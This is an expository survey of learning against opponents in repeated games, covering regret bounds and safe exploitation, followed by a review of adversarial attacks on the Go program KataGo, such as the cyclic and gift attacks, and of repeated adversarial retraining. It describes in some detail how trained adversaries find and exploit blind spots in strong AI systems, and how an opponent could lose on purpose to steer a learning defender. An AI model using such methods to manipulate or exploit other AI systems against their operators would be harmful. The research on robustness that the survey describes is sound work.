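In the theory of repeated games, a strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history. A learning opponent has a fixed strategy in this sense, because its learning rule determines how it responds to any history. An agent that uses Bayes' rule can therefore learn to predict a learning opponent, provided the agent's list of opponent types includes the opponent's learning rule.

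*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved the theorem mentioned earlier, under which such predictions become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem assumes that each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves and maximises its discounted payoff. It also assumes that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, which game theorists call a "grain of truth".

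A short calculation shows why a grain is enough for prediction. Let $w$ be the prior probability of the opponent's true strategy. The agent's forecast averages over all its types, so it gives any history at least $w$ times the probability that the true strategy gives it. This limits the total error over the whole game:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[d_t^2\right] \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \tfrac{1}{w},$$

where $d_t$ is the largest error in round $t$ in the probability of any move or group of moves. If $w$ is one in a thousand, the right-hand side is 3.45, so the agent can expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 345 rounds, however long the game lasts. If $w$ is one in a million, the figure is about 691. If $w$ is zero, there is no limit.

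The condition is hard to meet because every player chooses a best response to its own beliefs, and the other players' beliefs have to include that response. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case where it holds. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any belief about these strategies has the same form, so each player's choice is among the strategies the other considers. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, the best response may no longer be among those strategies, and the guarantee no longer holds.

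Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that this happens in many games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose both players are certain that the other's move depends only on the last ten rounds. If the agent's best strategy were also of that kind, the opponent could work out the agent's next move from those rounds and play whatever beats it. That reply also depends only on the last ten rounds, so the agent should be able to recognise it and would then change its play instead of losing every round. The agent's best strategy must therefore use a longer memory, which the opponent was certain it would not do.

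In a 1996 working paper, Nachbar assumes that the strategies players expect form a "neutral" set. The set cannot depend on the payoffs, and it must treat players and actions alike and include simple variants of its members. For each strategy that randomises, it must also include a deterministic one that always picks moves the first might have picked. In rock-paper-scissors, matching pennies and some other games, no beliefs then allow both players to learn to predict every pair of strategies in the set and also find a best response within it. For other games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, Nachbar proves the result for sufficiently impatient players. He accepts that prediction may still succeed in practice if players happen to start with compatible beliefs, but a theory that relies on this assumes much of the coordination it was meant to explain.

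Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to predict only the play that results when both of them optimise, not every pair of strategies. This removes the obstacle in many coordination games. For example, an opponent that always chose the wrong side of the road would hurt itself as well as the agent, so the agent can safely ignore that possibility. The obstacle remains in matching pennies, because an opponent that always beats the agent is optimising.

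Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a negative result without assuming that players use Bayes' rule. Players may use any learning rule and plan as far ahead as they like. The theorem assumes that they are perfectly rational, learn only from observed moves, and each have private payoffs. These differ from the payoffs of a standard zero-sum game by small random amounts, fixed before play begins.

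Suppose player B in matching pennies wins if the coins differ. B gets 1 for winning with tails, 1.02 for winning with heads, and −1 for losing. If B thinks only about the current round, it will randomise only if it is indifferent between the two sides, which happens when it predicts that player A will play heads with probability 2.02/4.02, or about 0.5025. With any other prediction, B will choose one side for certain. B's prediction depends on the history of play, and there are only finitely many histories of a given length. Since B's payoffs are random, the chance that one of these histories leads to exactly the prediction that makes B indifferent is zero. The same holds for A, so both players choose definite moves. If both also predicted these moves correctly, the player about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

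Foster and Young extend the proof to players who plan ahead. With probability one, some player never learns to predict, and its forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. An outside observer might not notice this. Under fictitious play, for instance, the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach equilibrium even though individual predictions keep failing. The proof relies heavily on perfect rationality, so it does not cover a player that randomises whenever two moves are nearly equal in value.

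### A set of beliefs that includes the believers

Leike and colleagues answered these results by constructing a very large class of strategies that does contain a grain of truth. It includes every strategy a computer can carry out, as well as the best responses of Bayesian players who consider the whole class.

Their construction uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that a program can query to find out whether another program will output 1 with probability above some number $p$. The other program may query the same oracle, which could create a paradox. For example, a program could query which output it is more likely to give and then give the other. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. In this example, it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the program outputs each half the time and neither answer is wrong.

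*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 2016 paper had not fully proved its solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies the proof. If Bayesian players share an oracle and know which repeated game they are playing, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The result does not contradict Nachbar, because the class of strategies includes randomised ones that have no deterministic counterpart in the class. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either. The class is countable, so payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle's answers are flexible enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

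If the players do not know the game, Bayesian reasoning can still fail. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, one player repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads and loses two thirds of the rounds. Each is almost certain that departing from its pattern would bring zero reward forever, so the loser never tries anything else. Thompson sampling solves this problem by having the agent draw one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and act as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using this method converge to approximate equilibrium even in unknown games. However, these agents sometimes try actions they consider dangerous, and in a real system that exploration could cause an irreversible accident of the kind the guarantee was supposed to prevent.

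These theorems show that mutually consistent beliefs are possible, but they do not give a practical design. Ordinary programs can approximate the oracle more and more closely but cannot compute the remaining error, and the theorems do not establish how many rounds convergence takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that are part of the world they model and that predict their own actions as well as each other's.

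### Limiting losses without predicting

An agent can do without accurate predictions if it aims only to do about as well as the best single move would have done. Regret measures how far it falls short. Let $a_t$ be the agent's move in round $t$, $b_t$ the opponent's move, and $u$ the agent's payoff. After $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

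Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, keeps this small. The agent tracks the total $U_t(a)$ that each move would have earned so far, and picks move $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta U_t(a)}$. Better moves become more likely, but none is ever ruled out. With $N$ moves, payoffs between −1 and 1, and $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln N / T}$, the expected regret satisfies

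$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \leq \sqrt{2T \ln N}.$$

For three moves and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 148 points, or about 0.015 points per round. The opponent can use any method and can know the agent's algorithm, as long as it chooses its move before seeing the agent's random draw for that round. The agent must see what every move would have earned, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors.

An opponent that knew the move-counting agent's rule could beat it in every round, but could take no more than about 0.015 points a round from Hedge on average. This is because Hedge averages at most about 0.015 points a round less than the best fixed move. The totals for always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors add up to zero whatever the opponent plays, so the best of them is at least zero. Hedge also exploits weak opponents. Against one that plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, it earns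 at least 0.235 points a round on average, close to the maximum of 0.25. An agent in a two-player zero-sum game can therefore have a guarantee against manipulation without an opponent model.

The best fixed move is a low standard when opponents change. Suppose an opponent plays rock 3,333 times, then paper 3,333 times, then scissors 3,333 times. Every fixed move earns zero overall, so an agent that also earns zero has no regret. An agent that noticed the two switches promptly would earn almost one point a round. Some algorithms do nearly as well as the best sequence of moves that changes only a few times.

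### When the opponent reacts

Regret also compares the agent's result with what another move would have earned against the same opposing moves, even though a reactive opponent would have played differently. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds gets 5 once and then 1 in each of the other rounds, for a total of 104. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Defecting was the best choice against each of those moves, so the agent has zero regret, even though it would have earned 300 by always cooperating.

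Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced policy regret in 2012 to account for this. It treats the opponent's move as a function of the agent's earlier moves:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\big(a, b_t(a, \dots, a)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\big(a_t, b_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\big).$$

The always-defecting agent has a policy regret of 196.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. An opponent might secretly choose one of two opening moves and punish the agent for the rest of the game if the agent makes it. The agent has to pick an opening move before it can learn which one is safe. If the opponent punishes the move the agent is more likely to make, the expected policy regret grows in proportion to the length of the game.

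Arora and colleagues showed that the agent can do better if the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent rounds. The agent repeats each move for a block of rounds, long enough for the opponent's reaction to settle, and compares the blocks' average payoffs. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of ten, cooperation earns an average of 2.7 to 3 points a round and defection 1 to 1.4, so the agent can see that cooperation is better. However, it learns more slowly this way. When the agent sees only the payoff of the move it made, the method's upper bound on policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, whereas ordinary regret in the same setting can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$.

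Markov games are harder still, because each game involves many decisions and the opponent can change its policy between games. Tian and colleagues studied in 2021 an agent that does not know the game and cannot see its opponents' actions. They compared it with the best fixed policy in hindsight. In games of $H$ steps, its regret after $K$ games can be of the order of

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{2^H K},\; K\right\}.$$

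With $H = 20$ steps, $2^H$ is about a million, so the regret can grow in proportion to the number of games for roughly the first million games. This is like trying to open a combination lock that gives no feedback until the whole combination is right.

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) studied what would let an agent avoid exponential regret. If the opponent reveals its full policy after every game, learning can be efficient, provided that either the agent is compared with only a few policies or the opponent has only a few to choose from. If both sets are large, regret can still be exponential. If the opponent does not reveal its policy, as is usual in practice, learning is hard even when both sets are small.

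Tian and colleagues obtained a positive result by using a weaker standard. Their agent can learn to earn about the value of a zero-sum game, with a shortfall that grows like $K^{2/3}$. An agent can therefore learn efficiently to avoid being beaten on average in these games, but in general it cannot learn efficiently to fully exploit a changing opponent's weaknesses.

### Exploiting an opponent within a limit

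An agent that already knows the game and has an opponent model can try to combine caution with exploitation. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed the restricted Nash response in 2007. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model $\hat{\pi}_j$ with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most:

$$\max_{\pi_i} \; p\, J_i(\pi_i, \hat{\pi}_j) + (1-p) \min_{\pi_j} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_j).$$

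With $p = 0$ this gives an equilibrium policy, and with $p = 1$ it gives a best response to the model. The table shows the result in rock-paper-scissors when the model predicts that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Trust in the model ($p$) | Agent's policy | Gain if the model is right | Largest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
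| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle policy gives up a third of the possible gain and removes two thirds of the risk. It risks only twice what it gains, because the agent never plays scissors, the move that loses to rock. Randomly alternating between always-paper and equilibrium play risked four times what it gained. But the method does not track past losses. If the model is wrong and the agent keeps relying on it, an opponent can take a third of a point in every round.

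Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed a stricter rule, under which the agent risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. The agent keeps a budget $k_t$ that starts at zero. In each round it chooses the best response to its model among policies whose worst-case payoff is at least $v - k_t$, where $v$ is the value of the game. It then updates the budget:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + J_i(\pi_t, b_t) - v.$$

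Here $J_i(\pi_t, b_t)$ is the average payoff of the agent's policy $\pi_t$ against the opponent's move $b_t$. The budget can never become negative, so over any number of rounds the agent's expected total payoff is at least what equilibrium play would guarantee.

The update uses the policy's average payoff because the agent can win by luck even when the opponent makes no mistake. An agent that risked its lucky winnings would sometimes lose them, and unlucky runs would bring no comparable gains to offset those losses. Its average payoff could then fall below the value of the game.

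In plain rock-paper-scissors, the budget never grows. The agent has to start with the equilibrium policy, which averages exactly zero against every move, so it must keep playing that policy forever, even against an opponent that always plays rock. Now suppose the opponent has a fourth move, "forfeit", with which it loses 2 points whatever the agent does. This move is dominated, meaning that another move is always better, so a sensible opponent would never use it. If the opponent forfeits once, the agent's budget rises to 2, and the agent can then play paper every time against an opponent that seems to favour rock. If the opponent switches to scissors and the agent loses two points, the budget returns to zero and the agent goes back to equilibrium play with no overall loss.

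Safe exploitation is therefore possible only in games where the opponent can make mistakes that equilibrium play already punishes. Poker allows many such mistakes, which helps explain why Li and Huang's agent could exploit errors in Leduc poker while keeping its losses small. The budget also limits what an opponent can gain by losing on purpose and then exploiting the agent's reply. Because the budget is counted in points rather than rounds, the opponent can on average win back no more than it gave away, even if the later rounds have higher stakes.

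Both methods need an accurate worst-case calculation, and the budget rule also needs the value of the game. In large games, researchers have replaced the exact calculation with trained opponents.

### Safe adaptation in larger games

Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, tested such a method on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". Two agents controlled different parts of each robot's body. One earned reward for moving it forward and the other for moving it backward. They first trained a pool of five policies for each side, and an "exploiter" that learned to beat the forward-moving agent.

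The agent then received records of ten episodes (5,000 steps) against the exploiter and built an explicit opponent model from them. Training pushed the model to imitate the recorded actions, stay close to the pool of earlier opponents, and play well against the agent. The agent retrained its policy against the model. Meanwhile, a second exploiter kept learning to beat the agent as it changed.

Shen and How scored each version on adaptation and on robustness to the second exploiter. On the adaptation scale, training directly against the first exploiter scores 1 and training only against the pool scores 0. On the robustness scale, these scores are reversed.

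| Version of the opponent model | Swimmer, adaptation | Swimmer, robustness | Ant, adaptation | Ant, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Not kept close to the pool | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Not trained to imitate the records | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Not trained against the agent | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Keeping the model close to the pool made the agent somewhat less adaptive but far more robust. Without that restriction, the agent did even worse against the second exploiter than an agent trained directly against the first. This is fairly good evidence that an agent can overfit to an opponent model and that a varied prior helps. But the test was easier than it looks. Shen and How chose their settings by checking results against both exploiters, so the second was not a fully independent test. They also started the second exploiter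 from a copy of the first, and one trained from scratch might have found other weaknesses.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, considered an agent that can study records of an opponent but cannot practise against it. The agent can still use the game itself for training. Let $C_D$ be the set of all policies that match the opponent's recorded behaviour. The agent prepares for the worst of them:

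$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in C_D} J(\pi, \mu).$$

The agent can exploit the opponent in situations where the records show what the opponent does. In other situations, it assumes the opponent will do whatever is worst for the agent. The restricted Nash response, by contrast, gives its opponent model equal weight in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

A maze game shows the difference. Two players race to exits with different prizes, and whoever arrives first wins the prize from the other. In one set of records, the agent always headed for a distant exit worth 256, and the opponent always won by going to one worth 64. An agent that copied this behaviour into its model expected the opponent always to go for the 64, so it planned to take an exit worth 16. The real opponent responded by taking a closer exit worth 4, and the agent lost 4 points. The conservative agent took a safe exit worth 1. Another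 set of records showed the opponent still going for the 64 when the agent headed for the 16. With those records, the conservative agent won the 16.

In larger games, Wu and colleagues train the agent and the opponent model against each other, with a penalty when the model departs from the records. They prove that once training has converged, the agent's worst-case result is within

$$R_M \sqrt{2\delta}\left(1 + \frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

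of the best possible. Here $R_M$ is the largest return the agent could gain or lose, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\delta$ is a measure (the KL divergence) of how far the model differs from the real opponent in the recorded situations. The promise is weak unless the model is extremely accurate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula allows a gap of 28 times the largest possible return, which rules out nothing. The gap falls to about 4% of that return only when $\delta$ is 0.0001.

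The experimental results were much better than the theorem guarantees. Wu and colleagues compared their conservative agent with one trained by ordinary self-play, which ignored the records, and one trained against a plain imitation of the opponent. In four football simulator scenarios with five opponents each, the conservative agent won 72% of games on average, the imitation-based agent 55% and the self-play agent 48%. The conservative agent had the highest win rate against 17 of the 20 opponents and tied for the highest against one. In the runner-and-blocker game described earlier, it won 78% on average against four opponents, compared with 64% and 56% for the other two agents.

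Poor records hurt the imitation-based agent most. In a chase game, the agent had to avoid three pursuers after learning from only ten recorded games against random play. It scored −29.8 when it trusted the imitation and −17.6 when it ignored the records. The conservative version scored −16.7, close to the −16.0 of an agent trained directly against the real pursuers. It also outperformed the restricted Nash response in this game at every level of trust that Wu and colleagues tried.

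However, all of these opponents kept a fixed policy. Wu and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the finished agent, as Shen and How did, so they measured how well the agent avoids misreading an opponent rather than how well it resists a deliberate attack. The method also assumes the opponent will repeat its recorded behaviour in the same situations. An opponent that knew someone was studying its games could play one way in those games and another way against the agent.

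### Shared interests, larger groups and harm

All these limits on losses are most useful in two-player zero-sum games. When agents have interests in common, limiting regret can make the joint result worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns at least one point more than cooperating against any given move, so an agent's average regret is at least the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates. To keep its regret below 0.015, it must cooperate in fewer than 1.5% of rounds. Two agents that meet this standard will almost always both defect, and each will get about 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

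Accurate prediction does not solve this problem either. Under Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players approach *some* equilibrium of the repeated game, which may be permanent mutual defection. The players who expected each other to cooperate until some round $t$ could end up there even though each predicts the other perfectly.

With more than two players, an equilibrium policy no longer limits an agent's losses, even in a zero-sum game. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two gives each of them one point. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average, and this is an equilibrium. Now suppose two of them secretly share a coin toss and both play the result. The third player differs from them half the time and loses two points each time, an average of one point a round. No policy can prevent this, because the third player cannot see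 the coin. Its regret is also about zero, since always playing heads or always playing tails would have done just as badly. Modeling the other two players jointly would reveal the collusion, but the third player could stop losing only by leaving the game or changing its rules.

The guarantees also don't cover harm that the designer left out of the rewards, such as the cost to customers in the earlier pricing examples. A designer can add a penalty for harm, but the guarantee then depends on the size of the worst possible harm. Hedge's limit grows in proportion to the range of payoffs. If the worst outcome in the three-move game is a loss of 1,000 points instead of 1, the limit over 10,000 rounds rises from 0.015 to about 7.4 points a round, which would permit around 74 of the worst outcomes in total.

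## Does repeated retraining stop new attacks in the game of Go?

When Gleave and colleagues retrained their simulated runner against an adversarial blocker, a newly trained blocker still beat it. But the runner was not very capable, and a much stronger agent might not have such weaknesses. Researchers have since tested this in Go, where programs play far better than people.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually 19 × 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

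Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, explain why Go should be an easy game in which to build a program that is hard to exploit. An attacker can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points, while someone attacking a language model can type almost anything. Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, so playing well and resisting attack do not conflict in principle. If retraining doesn't stop new attacks in Go, stopping them in more open-ended settings will probably be harder.

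All of these experiments retrain a policy. The Go programs have no explicit model of the opponent and plan as if the other player chose moves the same way they do.

### The first attack

KataGo, created by the programmer David Wu, is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then tries sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. By one estimate, a KataGo network from December 2023 needed 64 visits to play better than any human.

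In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. During its own search, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. This gave it a good but simplified opponent model, which left out KataGo's search.

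The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they made KataGo stronger, first by using later versions and then by giving it more search.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They blocked this attack with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

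The second adversary found what is now called the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and eventually captures it. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring, but it keeps estimating a high chance of winning even after the game is lost.

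This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. Yet the adversary loses to amateur players, even though KataGo beats every amateur. Human experts learned to use the attack, and it also worked against several other Go programs.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu attributes the flaw to a rule of thumb that sometimes fails. Players can usually judge whether a group is safe by looking at each small area of it separately, but this can give the wrong answer when the group loops back on itself to form a ring. People also get this wrong at first but learn the exception from a few examples. Rings are rare in self-play, so training put little pressure on KataGo to learn the exception.

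### Adding cyclic positions to training

An obvious remedy is to train KataGo on more positions that contain rings of stones. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. KataGo's judgement of many such positions changed sharply within two months, according to a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*.

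The original attacker eventually stopped winning, but new attackers still won. The table shows how different attackers fared against successive versions of KataGo. The last column compares the total computing power used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the amount used to train the version of KataGo it played.

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
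|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

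In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, apparently to capture one back. But most Go rules forbid recreating an earlier board position, which here blocks the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively captured then survives.

Wu analyzed this attack in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study. The same arrangement of stones appears fairly often in normal games, where it is harmless because the moves are played in a different order. In the adversary's positions, the network's predictions were the same under each version of the repetition rule, so it had not learned that the rule mattered there. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

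In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the second retrained cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the third cyclic adversary, which makes KataGo form a larger, oblong ring. They started from the May 2023 attacker, and the training took the equivalent of one GPU running for 293 days, about 0.7% of the compute KataGo's own training had used by then.

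The third adversary also won 35% of games against the older December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that version. The weakness it exploited had therefore existed before the February update, but the previous adversary had not found it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each attack reveals one weakness, repeating the process might eventually remove them all. Tseng and colleagues tested this with iterated adversarial training. They started with the undefended 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, and alternated between two steps:

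1. Train the defender until its results against the latest adversary stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to keep up its general skill.
2. Freeze the defender and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen level of search or uses up its computing budget.

The retraining ran for nine rounds. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. With 256 visits, defenders soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary, though rarely every game. They still resisted earlier attacks, probably because their training data included games from all the previous rounds. This is the replay method described earlier, and it seems to have worked well here.

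The adversary trained against the ninth defender still won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had never trained against more than 512. Training the adversary, including the earlier rounds, took 26% as much compute as training the defender. The adversary's last round took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the defender's total.

An outside attacker would not have the eight earlier defenders to practise on. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary directly against the ninth defender, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. With about 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. An adversary trained from the finished cyclic adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

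Both adversaries rediscovered forms of the cyclic attack. One led the defender to build its ring partly from "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that are normally very hard to separate. It then threatened to split a joint. The defender protected the joint and lost the whole ring on the next move. It could have saved the ring by instead capturing one of several exposed stones.

The two new adversaries' low win rates at 4,096 visits show that the retraining helped somewhat. The original adversary quickly went from beating undefended KataGo at low levels of search to beating it at high levels, and neither new adversary made that progress. But their low win rates are weak evidence that the ninth defender is safe at high search, because the ninth-round adversary won 42% of its games at high search.

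It is also hard to tell when an attack has failed. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to win at high levels of search. The ninth adversary beat the defenders from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, which might have seemed secure because the new adversaries in those rounds did poorly against them. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

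The defence also seems to have made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The ninth defender lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it had started from, with both using 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of strength by including so many games against adversaries. They also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training for simplicity, so those games may not account for the whole decline.

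### A different kind of network

All the Go programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. This design seemed a likely cause of the vulnerability because a ring of stones can stretch across much of the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program entirely on games against itself, using a vision transformer (a transformer designed for images). Training took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that the program plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

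The original adversary had never played a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. Even that small share is notable because the adversary is weak enough to lose to amateurs. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it still used a cyclic attack and won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

The result shows that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. It is less informative about how well a fully trained transformer would resist attacks, since this one had received less than 3% of the training of the 2022 KataGo. This transformer had also not been trained on cyclic positions, so the experiment did not test a transformer combined with the other defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play, with the blind spots described earlier, is a likely cause.

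A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has looked more promising against the known attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained such a network on a million games between strong human players, then had it play the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions in which a ring had already begun to form. The adversary won 23.91% of games against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network trained the same way.

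The comparison is fair, and it suggests that the design helps a network recognise rings. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network. Old attackers did even worse against KataGo's May 2024 version, winning between 0% and 3% of their games, but a new attacker then won 75%.

### Poor generalisation or too few attacks?

Tseng and colleagues' results have two plausible explanations, which suggest different remedies. One is that the networks do not learn the general idea from their training examples. Almost all the successful attacks were cyclic, and the differences between them hardly matter to a person, because the defender could have survived each one by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. A person who has learned to do this once can do it again. The retrained networks learned to handle particular kinds of ring but still misjudged others. If this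 is the main problem, more rounds of the same training will help only slowly, and a different design or training method may be necessary.

The other explanation is that the defenders were trained against too few attacks. Learning to defend against any single attack was reliable and took little compute, so a program trained on a large enough collection might be secure. Nine rounds produced only nine adversaries, some of them weak. Training those adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find varied attacks with less compute, or using population methods such as PSRO.

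How large the collection would have to be depends on how far each lesson carries over to other attacks, so the two explanations are connected. In his comment on the study, Wu lists features that change how a fight around a ring should be played. For instance, the ring may contain a large eye (an enclosed empty space), a small one or none. Its stones may be connected loosely or solidly. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture an outside group, making eyes, or both. These four features alone give

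$$3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 54$$

combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the number of empty points next to each group. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two weaknesses, more or less by chance, and then to stop looking.

At an average of 568 GPU-days per adversary, finding a separate attack for each combination would take about 30,700 GPU-days, more than the roughly 21,700 used to train the 2022 KataGo. The total could be much lower if learning one combination helps with others, or much higher once the remaining features are included.

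There is some evidence that lessons carry over. When Wu first added cyclic positions, the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall sharply. The second retrained adversary's win rate fell faster after he added its positions in 2024. That adversary had used nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, which suggests that fewer variations still worked. But 293 GPU-days were then enough to find a new attack that worked better against the updated version than its predecessor had against the old one. On balance, poor generalisation seems the more basic problem, because a network that learned the general idea would not need such a large collection of attacks.

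### A defender that did not update during the attack

In the nine-round experiment, the defender stayed fixed while an adversary trained against it. The adversary could play as many games as its budget allowed, and a trick that worked once would keep working. Wang and colleagues made the same assumption in the original attack. The assumption is realistic for a program that people download and run, since an attacker can practise on a private copy for months.

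Keeping the defender fixed during an attack is less realistic for a system that its developers run themselves and can update at any time. Tseng and colleagues found that a defender retrained between attacks remained vulnerable to the next one. They mention a defender that updates alongside its attacker as an option for future work but did not test one, so their study does not show whether it would have kept up.

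One of the adversaries did face a changing opponent. Over several months in 2023, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly switched the second retrained adversary's opponent to newer versions of KataGo as they came out, and the adversary still found a successful attack. However, KataGo was not learning from that adversary's games at the time, so its changes were not a response to the attack.

Each round of defence took 8 to 85 GPU-days of compute, while each round of attack took 238 to 1,195, which gives some reason to think that live updating could help. A defender that detected the attack developing might be able to respond long before the adversary finished training. But the adversary might then need only a small adjustment instead of a full new round, and nobody measured how much compute that would take. An attacker could also lose games on purpose to influence what the defender learned, as in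 the earlier poker and rock-paper-scissors examples.

The experiments provide even less evidence about explicit opponent models. KataGo loses these games largely because its network misjudges the position. A model that recognised the adversary's odd style might direct KataGo's search towards the moves that threaten the ring, but better predictions of the opponent's moves would not directly correct this error. They might help only if the search looked far enough ahead to reach the capture.

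### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

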